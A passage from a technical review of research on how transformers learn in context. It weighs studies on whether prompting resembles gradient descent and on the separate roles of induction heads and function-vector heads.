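Here q represents the current token, W₀ comes from the question alone and ΔW comes from the demonstrations. The demonstrations thus have the same effect as a change in the weights. This part of the argument only rearranges the formula for attention, so it applies equally to a page of irrelevant text and does not show that the change reduces any error. *Learning without training* (2025) derives a similar equivalence for the feed-forward layers, the other main component of a transformer, where the context acts like a simple change to the weights. Such an equivalence is compatible with both recognition and learning.

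Their experiments are more relevant. They compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples, using two pretrained models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Of the questions that fine-tuning corrected, prompting also corrected 86% and 89% on average. But prompting was much more accurate overall, so much of this overlap would be expected anyway. On SST-2, the smaller model scored 92.7% with prompting and would be expected to do about as well on almost any set of questions. It got 91.8% of the ones that fine-tuning had corrected. On Subj, too, the overlap was slightly below the model's overall accuracy with prompting. It was above that accuracy on the other four datasets, though some of the difference could be because the same questions are easy for both methods.

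Dai and colleagues also measured whether prompting and fine-tuning shifted the output of the models' attention layers in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity averaged 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one, compared with about 0 for random changes.

### Two re-examinations

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with a better baseline, an untrained model with the same architecture. Such a model cannot learn in context, so any similarity it shows must have another cause. On four of five datasets, its changes resembled those of fine-tuning at least as closely as the trained model's did. They also showed that Dai and colleagues' scaling method could produce a similarity of 0.25 between two random changes. Without this scaling,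 the trained model's average similarity fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

The result was less one-sided on a second measure, which compares changes in the attention weights. The trained model scored clearly higher on one sentiment dataset (0.31 compared with 0.05) and somewhat higher on two others. Deutch and colleagues' evidence is therefore stronger against Dai and colleagues' first measure than against the idea that there is any resemblance.

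They also object that prompting and gradient descent do their calculations in a different order. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. In gradient descent, the change to a layer also depends on all the layers above. A variant that updates each layer using only information available at that layer resembled prompting more closely, with an average of 0.17 instead of 0.10. That is still low, but a weaker version of the theory could still be true.

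Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, criticised applying findings about regression models to language models. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction would require more than 99.99% of the values in some of LLaMA's weight matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. The construction also divides by the number of examples, and it is unclear how a model would get the right number.

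Shen and colleagues also pointed out that the order of examples matters a great deal in a prompt but makes no difference in ordinary gradient descent, which averages over all of them. This does not refute Dai and colleagues, who fine-tuned on one example at a time, so order did matter. Shen and colleagues tested that kind of fine-tuning too, with LLaMA-7B on news topics, and found that prompting was still significantly more sensitive to order.

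The researchers compared the ten most probable next tokens and found less agreement between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples scored only 42% on the news topics and needed hundreds of examples to approach the accuracy of prompting. The researchers suggest that the model recognises the task from the examples and then uses what it already knows about it. Their fine-tuning ran for up to 200 passes over the examples, compared with one in Dai and colleagues' experiment, so some of the difference may come from overfitting. Even so, nobody has shown that pretrained language models carry out gradient descent as they read a prompt, and the best evidence for the theory still comes from models trained on regression.

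### Separate parts for recognition and learning

If few-shot prompting draws on both recognition and learning, different parts of a model might be responsible for each. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with the heads that carry function vectors in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups were mostly distinct. In seven models, the top 2% of each had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%.

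To measure a head's importance, Yin and Steinhardt disabled it by replacing its output with its average over many prompts, which removes whatever it contributed to a particular one. Disabling function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy much more than disabling induction heads did, and the difference was greater in larger models. Disabling induction heads initially lowered accuracy somewhat, but mainly because a few of them also carried function vectors. When the researchers left the top function-vector heads alone, disabling induction heads in models above a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads did.

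This seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much prediction error drops between the 50th and the 500th token, and on that measure induction heads mattered more in models of at least medium size. Induction heads help a model use earlier text in general, but contribute much less to tasks with ten demonstrations. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of heads were about equally important for few-shot accuracy. Few-shot prompting therefore seems to rely on both copying and task representation in small models, and more on task representation in larger ones.

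*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) looked for attention heads that directly serve each ability. The recognition heads gave more weight to the labels in the demonstrations, while the learning heads gave more weight to the new input. The recognition heads were also in later layers. Induction heads helped mainly by making all the labels in the prompt more probable, and did little to single out the correct one. This suggests that induction heads mostly contribute to recognition, even though their mechanism looks like learning from the example pairs. The name "learning heads" may overstate their role, because a model has to understand the new input whether it is applying a new mapping or a familiar one.

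Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared significantly earlier in training than function-vector heads, many of which started out as induction heads. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning to copy helps the model develop the more abstract mechanism. Yang and colleagues observed a similar pattern in OLMo-2-7B, which relied on the closest example early in training and combined rules later.

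Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied the first stage in a simplified two-layer transformer. The time until an induction head formed grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would make it take about four times as long. This shows that the training setup can affect when copying emerges even when model size is fixed. The result comes from a minimal task, though, and may not carry over to full language models.

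Recognition and learning may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities through pretraining and found that one often improved as the other declined. Models with stronger competition between the two tended to be worse at in-context learning overall. Niu et al., in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, followed the Pythia models through training and concluded that in-context learning is more than memorisation but not a symbolic algorithm.
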